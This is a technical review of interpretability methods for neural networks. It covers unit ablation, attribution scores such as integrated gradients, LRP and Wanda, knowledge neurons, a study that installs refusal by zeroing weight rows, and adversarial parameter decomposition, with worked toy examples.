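Many selective units may be left over from the first stage of training, which could explain why networks learn units they don't seem to need. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) followed ResNet-50 through 90 epochs, or passes through the training images. Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch, then fell over the next few in the early and middle layers. Penalizing selectivity in those layers from the start reduced the network's final accuracy, but starting the penalty one epoch later did almost no harm. It is still unclear why selective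 units help at that early stage.

In the fully trained ResNet-50, removing the most selective units first did less damage than removing units in random order, except in the last group of layers, where it did more. This difference between layers helps reconcile the earlier results, because Zhou and colleagues found their bed unit in the last convolutional layer, whereas most of the negative correlation in the CIFAR-10 network came from early layers. The last layers are the best place to look for units that matter to a particular class.

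### Ski resorts and the other 364 classes

Bau and colleagues ran the most complete version of this experiment in 2020, on the VGG-16 scene classifier whose units they had labeled. They removed the 512 units in the last convolutional layer one at a time and ranked them by how much worse the network became at recognizing ski resorts in the training images. The four most important units detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. They then removed sets of units together, without retraining the network, and tested it on new images.

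| Units left in the layer | Ski resorts against all other scenes (chance: 50%) | All 365 classes (chance: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| all 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| all but the top 4 | 64.0% | not reported |
| all but the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The middle column gives balanced accuracy, which makes the damage look smaller than it is. If the network hardly ever mistakes another scene for a ski resort, a balanced accuracy of 81.4 percent means it recognizes about 63 percent of ski resorts. Under the same assumption, it would recognize 28 percent without the top four units and 7 percent without the top 20.

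The top 20 units are clearly necessary for recognizing ski resorts, but it is less clear how specific they are to that class. Switching them off lowered overall accuracy by only 0.7 points. A single class can account for at most 0.27 of those points, so most of the loss came from other classes. If the loss was spread evenly, each of those classes lost about half a point. It may instead be concentrated in a few similar scenes, and the average would hide that, as it did for bedrooms.

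The last row shows that the same 20 units are nearly sufficient for ski resorts. The test includes other scenes, so it would catch a unit like h4, which makes the network label every image "dog" when it is the only unit left on. However, this result applies only within the units' own layer, because Bau and colleagues left all other layers intact.

The result for ski resorts was typical. Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced its balanced accuracy to 53.0 percent on average over the 365 classes. Keeping only those 20 units lowered it by 3.6 points on average.

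Classes must share units, because the layer is too small for each class to have its own 20. The 365 lists of 20 contain 7,300 entries, but there are only 512 units, so the average unit is on about 14 lists. Bau and colleagues also found that units that mattered to many classes were easier to interpret than units that mattered to one class or none, which counts against the idea of one unit per class. The network seems to recognize a ski resort by a combination of snow, mountains, houses and trees, and it uses each of these for other scenes as well.

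Evidence that doesn't involve removing units supports the same conclusion. Bau and colleagues altered photographs imperceptibly so that the network misclassified them. In one example, the network classified a photograph of a ski resort as a bedroom. The units for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, and the units for beds, heads and sofas became more active. Across more than 1,000 altered images, the units whose activations changed most were those important to the original class or the new one.

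### Removing trees and adding doors

In an image generator, the effect of a unit is visible in the picture. Bau and colleagues studied a generator that turns random numbers into pictures of churches. They set to zero the 20 units whose active regions best matched the trees. Across 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3 percent. Buildings stayed the same, and the generator filled in the walls and windows that the trees had hidden.

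They also did the reverse, forcing 20 door units to a high activation at a chosen spot. Doors appeared in plausible places, particularly where there was already a window, but almost never in the sky or on a tree. Their size and style suited the building.

These experiments test the labels more directly than the ski-resort experiment, because the researchers chose units by their labels rather than by the damage caused by switching them off. The labels were useful but didn't identify every unit that helps to draw trees, since nearly half the tree area survived and other units must therefore contribute.

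### Transformers and other recent models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have extended these experiments to newer models, and units that matter are still much easier to find than units that matter to only one class. *ReMem* (2025) shows pictures of what activates the ten most influential units in a late MLP block of a vision transformer and reports that these units are highly predictive of the class, but this claim rests only on looking at the images. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) has a stronger test. In transformer-based vision models, removing the circuits identified for particular concepts lowered accuracy by 33.85 points, while removing the same number of random parts lowered it by 0.81. The circuits are clearly important, but showing that they are specific to their concepts would require a comparison with the circuits for other concepts.

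Removing units can also make other classes easier to recognize. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) examined an audio model that sorts music by genre and removed 26 units that were specific to both classical music and jazz. This had a more targeted effect than removing random units and improved recognition of country and pop.

*Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) reports that removing attention heads associated with gender bias raised accuracy on pictures of doctors by 7.6 points and lowered it on nurses by 5.4, while average accuracy over 19 classes stayed the same. The heads had been causing the model to label female doctors as nurses and had also inflated its accuracy on nurses.

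*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) removed features instead of units. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Removing selected features from one layer raised accuracy from 22.4 to 36.6 percent on the group of images that the model handled worst, and raised overall accuracy slightly. Removing random features from that layer had almost no effect. That layer was the best of 12, and several others showed hardly any improvement.

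Switching off units can make a model that produces language break down entirely. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) studied models that describe images. In one of them, switching off 0.33 to 1.63 percent of the units in the part that links vision to language stopped the model from recognizing what was in a picture, though it could still write fluently. Switching off critical units in the language part destroyed both comprehension and writing. The model needs those units to describe anything at all, so they aren't specific to a class such as dogs.

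Li and Subramani, whose comparison of circuits appeared in the first section, also removed only the attention heads and MLP blocks that belonged to one task's circuit and not to another's. When they did this for addition, the task lost 95 percent of its accuracy and the others lost 25 percent. For the remaining tasks, removing the supposedly exclusive parts harmed other tasks at least as much as the task whose circuit they belonged to. Mean ablation and zero ablation led to the same main conclusions.

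### Damage from unfamiliar activations

When accuracy on a class drops after an ablation, the network may have lost information about that class. But the later layers may also be making mistakes because they are receiving a combination of activations that never occurred in training.

Some vision transformers have registers, which are extra slots that don't correspond to any part of the image. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) reports that setting the registers to zero lowered classification accuracy by up to 36.6 points. Replacing them with the average register, random noise or registers from other images kept accuracy within about 1 point of the original. The later layers therefore need register-like activations, but not the ones from the particular image, so zeroing alone would have wrongly suggested that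 the registers hold vital information about that image.

Replacing components with zeros also seems too disruptive in language models. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that a cut-down model had to keep more components to work well when the others were replaced with zeros than when they were replaced with averages.

But mean ablation sometimes does significantly more damage than zero ablation, as Morcos and colleagues found in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. A likely reason is that ReLU units are often at zero but rarely at their average value. Mean ablation can also do too little damage to be informative. In *Thinking Sparks!*, it often barely distinguished one group of heads from another, so the researchers used zeros and interpreted the results only as showing what happens under complete removal. The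 best safeguard is to try more than one replacement value and distrust any result that appears with only one.

### Compensation by other parts

Other parts can also make up for some of the loss, as the backup attention head described in the first section did. Researchers call this self-repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) uses an approximate formula to measure it:

change in score ≈ −(direct effect of the head) + self-repair.

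If a head adds 3 points directly to the correct answer's lead, and removing it reduces the lead by only 1 point, then self-repair is 2 points. For one head in a language model, self-repair grew steadily as researchers continued training the model on the relevant task. Further training can therefore make an ablation result out of date.

The usual explanation is that backups take over when the main part fails. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, October 2026) proposes instead that some parts counteract the main part all the time, and that removing the main part also removes this effect. Suppose a unit adds 3 points to the correct answer's lead, and a later unit responds by subtracting 1. Removing the first unit also ends the subtraction, so the lead falls by 2 instead of 3. A third of the damage seems to have been repaired, although no backup has switched on.

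To distinguish the two explanations, Ahmad and colleagues changed the main unit's activation gradually. They gave four language models true statements, each paired with a false one that was otherwise identical, and asked whether the statements were true. In each model, one or two units were responsible for 53 to 57 percent of the lead of the correct answer. The researchers set these units to various values v and expressed each value as a dose,

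λ = 2(m − v)/Δ,

where Δ is the unit's activation on the paired statement minus its activation on the current one, and m is the midpoint between the two. A dose of 1 leaves the unit as it was, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the unit its value from the paired statement.

This scale shows another problem with zero ablation. Suppose a unit's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on the false one. Setting the unit to zero pushes both statements toward "false" and doesn't remove the unit's signal from either. For the true statement, m is 4 and Δ is −4, so the dose is 2 × 4/(−4) = −2, well past the value for the false statement. For the false statement, the dose is +2, which strengthens the signal that was already there.

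A backup that switches on in an emergency should stay at its usual level until the dose falls far enough, and then jump. Instead, for doses between −1 and 1, the contribution of later units followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ.

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the main unit, and γ is the strength of the connection. Units with a negative γ are counterweights, which work against the main unit's signal. Of the 81 later units and other directions that the main units could influence, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted results at intermediate doses reasonably well.

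This is good evidence that some apparent repair is the release of constant opposition. But it comes mainly from one task, and from parts the researchers selected for promoting or suppressing words related to truth. The researchers also tested GPT-2 Small on sentences like the one about John and Mary. Seven of the ten attention heads they could examine followed the rule, all as counterweights. The rule may not account for the other three.

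Either kind of compensation makes it harder to delete a behavior. A backup may look useless while the main part is working, and a counterweight may even look harmful, so removing parts one at a time from the intact model will miss both. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) therefore starts with a set of parts already chosen for removal and searches for parts whose removal has a larger effect once that set is gone. In the four-unit network, this would find h3 after h2 is removed.

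## Scoring units and weights by attribution

Removing parts one at a time takes too long in a large model. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) count about 1.4 million neuron rows outside the first and last layers of LLaMA-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. Testing each row on 128 short texts would take about 176 million runs of the model. Researchers therefore compute an attribution score for every part at once and remove parts only to check the scores. The scores that take the least compute use only the weights, while those that take more trace how a part affects a particular answer.

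### Weight magnitude

The simplest score for a weight is its magnitude, |w|, and for a neuron row, the average magnitude of its weights. Engineers have long used magnitude to prune networks, shrinking them by setting the smallest weights to zero. According to *Wanda++* (2025), a paper on pruning language models, this relies on the weights' inputs having similar sizes.

In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (July 2026), Chen, Yin and colleagues tested whether large weights matter most. They removed weights one at a time from image classifiers, ranked the weights by the effect on accuracy, and compared the top 10 percent with the largest 10 percent. The two groups shared at most about 25 percent of their weights, compared with 10 percent expected by chance. The evidence is weak for the larger networks, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge,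 because removing one of millions of weights barely changes accuracy, which makes the ranking noisy.

Removing weights in groups gave a clearer result. The researchers sorted the weights of two ResNets into ten equal groups by magnitude, set one group to zero, and retrained the remaining weights for 20 epochs. The networks recovered from losing any group except the largest 10 percent. When the researchers divided that group further, nearly all the lasting damage came from a narrow band around the top 0.1 percent, so most large weights are not hard to replace.

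Magnitude can't show which weights encode cats, because it is the same whatever image the network is processing.

### Magnitude times activation

A weight of 0.2 on an input of 50 adds 10 to a unit's sum, while a weight of 1 on an input of 1 adds only 1. Magnitude pruning would remove the 0.2 first. This matters in large language models, where a few internal features are about 100 times larger than the rest. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, therefore proposed Wanda (pruning by weights and activations), which scores the weight from input j to output i as

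S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖,

where ‖X_j‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of input j over all the words in a sample of text. Removing the weight changes output i by W_ij times the input at every word, so the square of the score is exactly the total squared change in that output. Wanda is therefore a kind of ablation score, but it measures the effect only on the layer's own output, which later layers may or may not use.

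In their method, Wanda, Sun and colleagues compare weights only within the same row of a weight matrix and remove an equal share of each row. Removing half the weights of LLaMA-7B this way lowered its average accuracy on seven tasks from 60.0 to 54.2 percent, whereas magnitude pruning lowered it to 46.9 percent. In LLaMA-65B, Wanda lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points.

### Gradient times activation

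To measure a unit's effect on an answer, a score has to account for everything between the unit and the answer, and the gradient does this. If F is an output, such as the cat score, and h_i is a unit's activation, then setting the unit to zero lowers F by approximately

h_i · ∂F/∂h_i.

This is a first-order estimate: it assumes F keeps changing at its current rate until h_i reaches zero. In the four-unit network, the dog score is 0.5 times h4, so the estimate for h4 is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The estimate is exact here because the score changes at a constant rate. Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching instead, by multiplying the gradient by the difference between the new activation and the old one. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the estimate for every unit.

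The estimate can be far off when the later layers are strongly nonlinear. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared the estimate with actual patching in 14 combinations of language model and task. For the five parts with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7 and 69 percent of the range of true effects. One attention head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest true effect but ranked 27th by the estimate.

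Zhang and Wang reduce the error by adding a term for how the gradient changes as the activation changes. On one GPT-2 task, this lowered the error from 18 to 12 percent, or to 3 percent when they split that change into five steps. In another model, the one-step correction overshot and raised the error from 22 to 47 percent.

*AtP* (2024) identifies two reasons why attribution patching misses parts that matter. A part's positive and negative effects may cancel out, or attention may be saturated, in which case a small change has no effect even though a large one would.

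### Saturation and integrated gradients

Gradient times activation can miss the units that produce an output when that output is saturated. Suppose the cat score in the four-unit network is now the smaller of 1 and h2 + h3, and both units are at 1. Their sum is 2, so a slight change in either unit leaves the cat score at 1. Both gradients are therefore 0, and gradient times activation gives each unit an attribution of 0, even though they alone produce the cat score.

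Integrated gradients, introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), solves this by averaging the gradient over a path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input. The original method scores pixels. Applied directly to the hidden units of one layer, with a baseline activation of zero, it becomes

IG_i = h_i · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h_i at αh) dα,

where αh means that all the layer's activations are at a fraction α of their actual values. In the example, the sum of the two units is 2α. The gradient for each unit is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so its average is 0.5. Each unit therefore scores 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the two scores add up to the output of 1. This property, called completeness, always holds: the scores add up to the difference between the output at the actual input and the output at the baseline.

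The path determines how the total is divided. If h2 rose to 1 before h3 started to rise, h2 would score 1 and h3 would score 0.

In a real network, the hidden units don't rise in step as the image brightens from black. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, therefore change the input and follow each unit's activation as it responds. They call the result conductance:

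conductance_i = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h_i) · (dh_i/dα) dα.

*Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) showed that this is the same as integrated gradients on the hidden layer, computed along the path that the units actually take.

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared several scores with the effect of removing single filters from an image classifier, using the ten highest-scoring filters for each of 100 images. The correlation with the effect of removal was 0.07 for activation alone, 0.79 for conductance and 0.92 for the simpler gradient times activation. But they point out that the test favors gradient times activation, because removing one filter at a time is much like measuring a gradient. In the saturated example, removing h2 alone leaves the cat score at 1, which fits the score of 0 that gradient times activation gives h2, but not the 0.5 from integrated gradients. Removing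 both units lowers the cat score to 0, which only integrated gradients reflects. Which score is better therefore depends on whether someone wants to predict the effect of a single removal or find all the parts that contribute to an answer.

Conductance also did well at finding small groups of filters that matter. The layers studied contain 5,484 filters, but removing an average of 3.7 with high conductance was enough to change the network's prediction.

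### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and divides it among the units below in proportion to what each one contributed, then repeats this layer by layer. In its basic form, unit i receives

R_i = Σ_j (a_i w_ij / Σ_k a_k w_kj) · R_j,

where a_i is the unit's activation, w_ij is its weight into unit j in the next layer, and R_j is the relevance of unit j. If a score of 4 comes from 3 × h2 + 1 × h3 with both units at 1, then h2 receives 3 and h3 receives 1.

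*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) shows that if all activation functions are piecewise linear, like ReLU, LRP amounts to gradient times input. LRP can therefore have the same problem with saturation. For example, a ReLU network can compute the smaller of 1 and s as 1 − ReLU(1 − s). When s is 2, the ReLU outputs 0, so the basic rule gives no relevance to the units that feed into it. DeepLIFT, a related method from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), avoids this by propagating differences from a reference input. Versions of LRP for transformers use extra rules for attention, so their scores can differ from gradient times activation.

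### Fisher information for single weights

Gradients can also score single weights, but in a trained network a first-order estimate averaged over the training data would make almost every weight look unimportant. Training has already brought the average gradient of the error close to zero, so slightly increasing a weight would lower the error on some images and raise it on others by about the same total amount.

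Fisher information avoids the cancellation by squaring the gradient before averaging:

F_i = average of (∂ log p(y|x) / ∂w_i)²,

where p(y|x) is the probability that the network gives to answer y for input x. If the gradients on two images are 2 and −2, their average is 0, but the average of their squares is 4. When the answers y come from the network's own predictions, F_i also equals the average curvature of the error, so removing the weight raises the error by approximately ½ F_i w_i². A weight of 0.5 with a Fisher information of 4 would raise it by 0.5.

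This estimate ignores interactions between weights, so, like Wanda, it would miss a weight whose removal matters only once another weight is gone. Some methods for deleting a class compare each weight's Fisher information on the forget set with its Fisher information on the retain set.

### From general importance to a single class

A part can score highly for a class because it contributes to every class. Suppose the original four-unit network, without the limit on the cat score, has a fifth unit that is always at 1 and adds 2 to both class scores. On a cat image, gradient times activation for the cat score is 2 for the fifth unit and only 1 each for h2 and h3. By this measure the fifth unit is the most important one for cats, but it has no effect on whether the network outputs "cat" or "dog".

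Scoring a contrast solves this problem. If F is the cat score minus the dog score, the new unit gets 2 − 2 = 0. Units h2 and h3 still get 1 each, and h4 gets −0.5 because it contributes more to the dog score than to the cat score.

Researchers can also compare two sets of inputs by subtracting a part's average score on one set from its average on the other. This removes whatever the two sets have in common, which can hide a part the network needs. For example, unit h4 contributes −0.5 to the contrast on both cat and dog images, so the difference is 0, even though the network needs h4 to recognize dogs. Patching misses h4 for the same reason.

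Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, find class-specific groups of channels in a different way. Their method, CODEC, works as follows:

1. Use integrated gradients to score every channel in a layer of ResNet-50 for its contribution to the network's top answer, on each of 50,000 images.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder to rewrite these scores as combinations of a limited number of "modes", which are groups of channels that tend to contribute together.
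3. For each class, find the modes that are strongest on images of that class.
4. Remove the channels with the most weight in those modes, or remove all the others.

For the class "black widow", removing 2 percent of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on black widows and had little effect on other classes. Keeping only selected channels produced a network that could recognize only the target class. Across the classes, the researchers could eliminate a class by removing fewer channels with modes based on contributions than with modes based on activations. This is good evidence that contributions are a better guide than activations, since the two versions differ only in which of these the autoencoder was trained on.

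It is less clear how specific these channels are. Melander and colleagues measured damage to other classes on a randomly chosen class, which would rarely be another of ImageNet's spiders. They also used only positive contributions, so the modes leave out channels that help by suppressing wrong answers. The method worked less well for removing classes from a vision transformer.

### Knowledge neurons

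In 2021, researchers used attribution to search for individual facts in a language model. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, studied BERT, an early transformer that fills in missing words. They gave it sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank, and scored the units in its MLP blocks by

score_i = h_i · ∫₀¹ (∂P/∂h_i at αh_i) dα,

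where P is the probability of the correct answer.

This formula resembles integrated gradients but moves only one unit from zero to its actual value. The integral therefore equals P with the unit intact minus P with the unit at zero, which is the effect of zero ablation. As written, the score would give 0 to both h2 and h3 in the saturated example and would miss any fact that the model stores redundantly.

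For each fact, Dai and colleagues kept the units that scored highly on many wordings of it, assuming that units specific to one wording encode grammar or vocabulary rather than the fact. This left about four "knowledge neurons" per fact. Two facts about the same relation, such as the capitals of two countries, shared 1.2 of them on average, and facts about different relations shared almost none.

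Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29 percent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 percent. Doing the same to units chosen for high activation had almost no effect. This was an early demonstration that attribution finds units that affect the model's answer when selecting by activation does not.

The results for editing were weaker. When the researchers changed the outgoing weights of these units to replace facts, the new answer became the model's top choice in 34 percent of cases, compared with none for random units. They also tried to erase whole relations by zeroing the outgoing weights of 20 units. Doing this for places of birth roughly doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, on that relation and raised it by only 1 percent on other relations. Doing it for places of work raised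 perplexity on other relations by 10 percent.

The correct answer kept about 71 percent of its probability without the four units, which doesn't support the idea that they store the fact. Most of what produces the answer must be elsewhere, or the rest of the model must compensate. Dai and colleagues tested only fill-in-the-blank sentences with one-word answers, and left open whether the model uses the same units when it reasons with a fact. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) later used the activity of knowledge neurons to judge whether models recall facts while reasoning, but had to assume that a fact's neurons stay the same in different contexts. Huang and colleagues' negative results on units labeled by GPT-4, described earlier, are another reason to be cautious about assigning facts to single units.

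### Testing seven scores by removing rows

Most of these scores are estimates of what would happen if someone removed a part, so the obvious test is to remove the parts they rank highest and lowest. In July 2026, Eswar and colleagues did this for seven ways of ranking neuron rows in five language models with 1 to 12 billion weights:

- random numbers
- magnitude, averaged over the row
- Wanda, summed over the row
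- mean activation, the average size of the row's output
- LRP, in a version designed for transformers
- integrated gradients, with 16 steps
- a consensus score, which averages a row's ranks under LRP and integrated gradients

They pooled all the rows of a model into one ranking, set the lowest-ranked 30 percent to zero, and measured the model's perplexity without retraining it. They then did the same with the highest-ranked 30 percent of the intact model. A good score should give low perplexity in the first case and high perplexity in the second. The researchers call the difference the validity gap:

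gap = perplexity without the highest-ranked rows − perplexity without the lowest-ranked rows.

They also measured rank stability, the Spearman correlation between a ranking based on 8 texts and one based on 128. The table shows the results for LLaMA-3.1-8B, which has a perplexity of 10.6 when intact.

| Score | Rank stability | Perplexity without lowest 30% | Perplexity without highest 30% | Validity gap |
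|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 762,286 | 645,432 | −116,854 |
| Magnitude | – (uses no texts) | 1.05 million | 2.03 million | 976,135 |
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 | 615,995 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 | 790,875 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 | 8.32 million | 8.32 million |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 97.8 | 1.40 million | 1.40 million |
| Consensus | 0.945 | 66.1 | 1.54 million | 1.54 million |

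The perplexity without the lowest-ranked rows is the most informative column. Guessing at random among the roughly 128,000 tokens in LLaMA's vocabulary would give a perplexity of about 128,000, so any value above that means the model is useless. The validity gap mostly compares such values. By that measure, LRP looks about six times better than integrated gradients, although removing the rows LRP ranked lowest did over eight times as much damage.

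Wanda's ranking was almost perfectly reproducible, but removing the rows it ranked as unimportant destroyed the model. In Qwen3-8B, this even did more damage than removing the rows it ranked highest. Stability is therefore no evidence that a score identifies the parts that matter. Magnitude would always produce the same ranking because it doesn't use any texts, and Wanda's row scores also depend heavily on the weights, which don't change from text to text. A less stable score isn't necessarily better either, because integrated gradients was both more stable than LRP and better at identifying rows the model could do without.

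This is consistent with the good results of Sun and colleagues, who used Wanda to compare single weights within a row. The audit adds up the scores over each row and compares rows from different layers, so large inputs in one layer can raise the scores of all its rows, whether or not the model depends on those rows.

Even with the best scores, removing 30 percent of rows sharply reduced the model's average accuracy on eight tasks. It fell from 67.1 percent to 39.2 percent with the consensus score and 38.3 percent with integrated gradients. With LRP it fell to 29.2 percent, slightly below the 31.6 percent for random rows. Removing 10 percent of rows left accuracy at 58.4 percent with integrated gradients but only 32.5 percent with LRP.

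A score could also do well just by choosing the right layers. To test this, Eswar and colleagues removed random rows, taking as many from each layer as LRP or integrated gradients had. For integrated gradients, the random rows gave a perplexity of 1,301, much worse than the 97.8 for the rows it had chosen. For LRP, the random rows gave 459, better than the 830 for LRP's own rows, and they also did better than LRP's in Qwen3-8B. On this test, LRP's advantage over plain random removal seems to come entirely from choosing less important layers.

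### Installing refusal by zeroing rows

Eswar and colleagues then used the scores to change one behavior. They wanted models to refuse harmful requests more often, and looked for rows whose removal would have this effect. They combined both kinds of contrast:

1. Take 64 harmful prompts, each paired with a similar harmless one.
2. For each prompt, take the model's scores for words that begin a refusal, such as "Unfortunately", minus its scores for words that begin a helpful answer, such as "Sure".
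3. Use LRP or integrated gradients to measure how strongly each row pushes this difference toward helping.
4. Rank the rows in each layer from 0 to 1, separately for harmful and harmless prompts, and subtract the harmless rank from the harmful one.
5. Subtract a penalty, λ times the row's importance for predicting ordinary text, which is also a rank from 0 to 1.
6. Set the highest-scoring rows to zero.

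If λ is 0.5, a row with ranks of 0.9 on harmful prompts, 0.3 on harmless prompts and 0.4 on ordinary text scores 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.4. A row that ranks 0.95 on both harmful and harmless prompts scores zero or less, however important it is.

In the instruction-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B, this raised refusals of hateful and criminal requests to between 82 and 95 percent. The unedited model refused 49 percent of hateful requests. The edited models refused at most 8 percent of the matching harmless prompts, and their perplexity rose by only 2 to 4. Zeroing rows with high mean activation instead lowered refusals of hateful requests to 12 percent.

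The edits had side effects. Accuracy on math word problems fell by 22 to 34 points, and refusals rose from 30 percent to between 57 and 88 percent on a harder set of harmless prompts that look harmful.

The researchers compared LRP's rows with random rows from the same layers, averaging over three random choices:

| Type of request | Share of rows zeroed | Refusals with LRP's rows | Refusals with random rows in the same layers |
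|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81.4% | 27.4% |
| Crime | 2% | 92.6% | 26.4% |
| Adult | 1% | 49.8% | 4.3% |
| Medical | 10% | 76.8% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 10% | 56.0% | 0.5% |

The choice of rows within each layer clearly matters here, unlike in LRP's results for ordinary text. The evidence is strongest for hate and crime. For medical and legal requests, even zeroing the 10 percent of rows selected with LRP ruined the model's general abilities. Random selection has no penalty to protect the rows needed for language, so the models with random rows zeroed may have refused so rarely because they could no longer write a refusal.

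Eswar and colleagues call a set of rows sufficient if zeroing it produces the intended effect, and they don't claim that the set is necessary or unique. By the definitions in the first section, though, their experiment is closer to a test of necessity, because the model stops complying with harmful requests when the rows are zeroed.

LRP and integrated gradients installed refusal through largely different rows. The top 1 percent of rows under each method had a Jaccard overlap of 3 to 6 percent for every model and type of request, compared with about 0.5 percent between LRP rows and random rows. The researchers conclude that refusal is redundant and that many sets of rows can install it.

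Removing either set stops the model from complying, so the two sets act more like an AND gate, unlike h2 and h3, which are redundant and form an OR gate. If compliance does work this way, someone who wants to suppress it needs to find only one of the sets. Finding one would still not show where the model stores refusal, because another score would have selected different rows.

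## Splitting the weights themselves into components

The scores in the previous section rank parts chosen in advance, such as rows, filters or single weights. These divisions are convenient for engineers, but there is no particular reason for training to put one computation in each row. If a computation spans many rows, and each row takes part in many computations, no ranking of rows will isolate it. Parameter decomposition instead writes the weights as a sum of simpler pieces, called parameter components, and searches for a sum in which only a few pieces matter on any one input.

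### A layer in which no unit belongs to a class

Suppose a layer has two inputs, two units and the weights

W = [2, 1; 1, 2],

with a semicolon between the rows. Cat images produce the input (1, 1) and dog images produce (1, −1). All four weights affect the output for both classes, and so do both units. But W is also the sum of two pieces:

A = [1.5, 1.5; 1.5, 1.5] and B = [0.5, −0.5; −0.5, 0.5].

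| Input | Output of A | Output of B | Output of W |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat (1, 1) | (3, 3) | (0, 0) | (3, 3) |
| dog (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| faint mixture of both (1, 0) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | (2, 1) |

The layer's response to cats comes entirely from piece A, and its response to dogs entirely from piece B. Subtracting A from the weights removes the response to cats and leaves the response to dogs unchanged. Setting either row of the weights to zero would damage both responses.

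Both pieces have rank one, which means that each is a product uvᵀ of two lists of numbers, u and v. Each piece takes the dot product of the input with v, its single read direction, and adds that multiple of u, its single write direction, to the output. For A, v is (1, 1) and u is (1.5, 1.5). For a cat image, the dot product is 1 + 1 = 2, so A adds 2 × (1.5, 1.5) = (3, 3) to the output. For a dog image, the dot product is 1 − 1 = 0, so A adds nothing.

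### Adversarial parameter decomposition

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split up a whole language model in this way. Several of them work at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), has these steps:

1. Write every weight matrix as W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ, where Δ is a remainder that makes the sum exact. There can be more pieces than rows, so the method can also separate computations in superposition.
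2. For each token (a word or word fragment) in a text, give every piece an importance g_c between 0 and 1. A helper network computes these numbers from the model's activations, and learns to do so while the pieces are still changing. An importance of 1 means that the piece has to stay, and 0 means that it can go. The remainder always has an importance of 0.
3. Multiply each piece by a mask, m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c)·r_c, where r_c can be any number from 0 to 1. A piece with an importance of 1 keeps its full strength whatever r_c is. A piece with an importance of 0 can have any strength from none to full.
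4. Compare the masked model's predictions with the original's. Adjust the pieces and the helper network so that the predictions match while few pieces count as important.

Goodfire's *Paper Summary* uses the fact that Paris is the capital of France as an example. It should be possible to remove this fact from the weights without changing the model's performance on prompts that don't require it.

The comparison in step 4 uses the KL divergence, Σ p·log(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities that the original and the masked model give to each possible next token. It is zero when the two models agree completely. If E(r) is the average divergence for one choice of masks, training minimizes a weighted sum of five terms:

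| Term | Formula | What it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| Random ablation | average E(r) over random r | unimportant pieces that affect the output |
| Worst-case ablation | largest E(r) an optimizer can find | the same, for the most harmful combination |
| Importance | Σ_c g_c^p, averaged over tokens | using many pieces on one token |
| Frequency | Σ_c g_c^p · log₂(1 + n_c), averaged over tokens | pieces that matter on many tokens |
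| Remainder | average squared entry of Δ | leaving weights out of the pieces |

Here p is a positive exponent, and n_c is the sum of g_c^p over all tokens in the current batch. If every importance is 0 or 1, the importance term counts the important pieces.

The frequency term is needed because a rank-one piece can still combine two unrelated computations, as a polysemantic unit can. Suppose a piece matters on eight tokens, four for one reason and four for another. Splitting it in two leaves the importance term unchanged, since one piece matters on each token either way. The frequency term, summed over the batch, falls from 8 × log₂9, or about 25, to 2 × 4 × log₂5, or about 19, so splitting lowers the combined penalty.

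### Why every combination has to work

Removing all the unimportant pieces at once and checking that the predictions stay the same is too easy a test, as the two-by-two layer shows. The mixed input (1, 0) needs both A and B, but a decomposition could instead use a single extra piece for that input, R = [2, 0; 1, 0], which turns (1, 0) directly into (2, 1). To keep the sum equal to W, it would also need −R, which it would never mark as important. With only the important pieces switched on, the layer would give the right output for all three inputs. A method could therefore pass the test by memorizing a separate piece for every input, without finding anything about how the network works.

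Switching off −R while leaving R on changes the output on a cat image from (3, 3) to (5, 4), although neither piece is supposed to matter for that image. VPD requires the output to stay the same whichever combination of unimportant pieces is switched off, so it rules out R.

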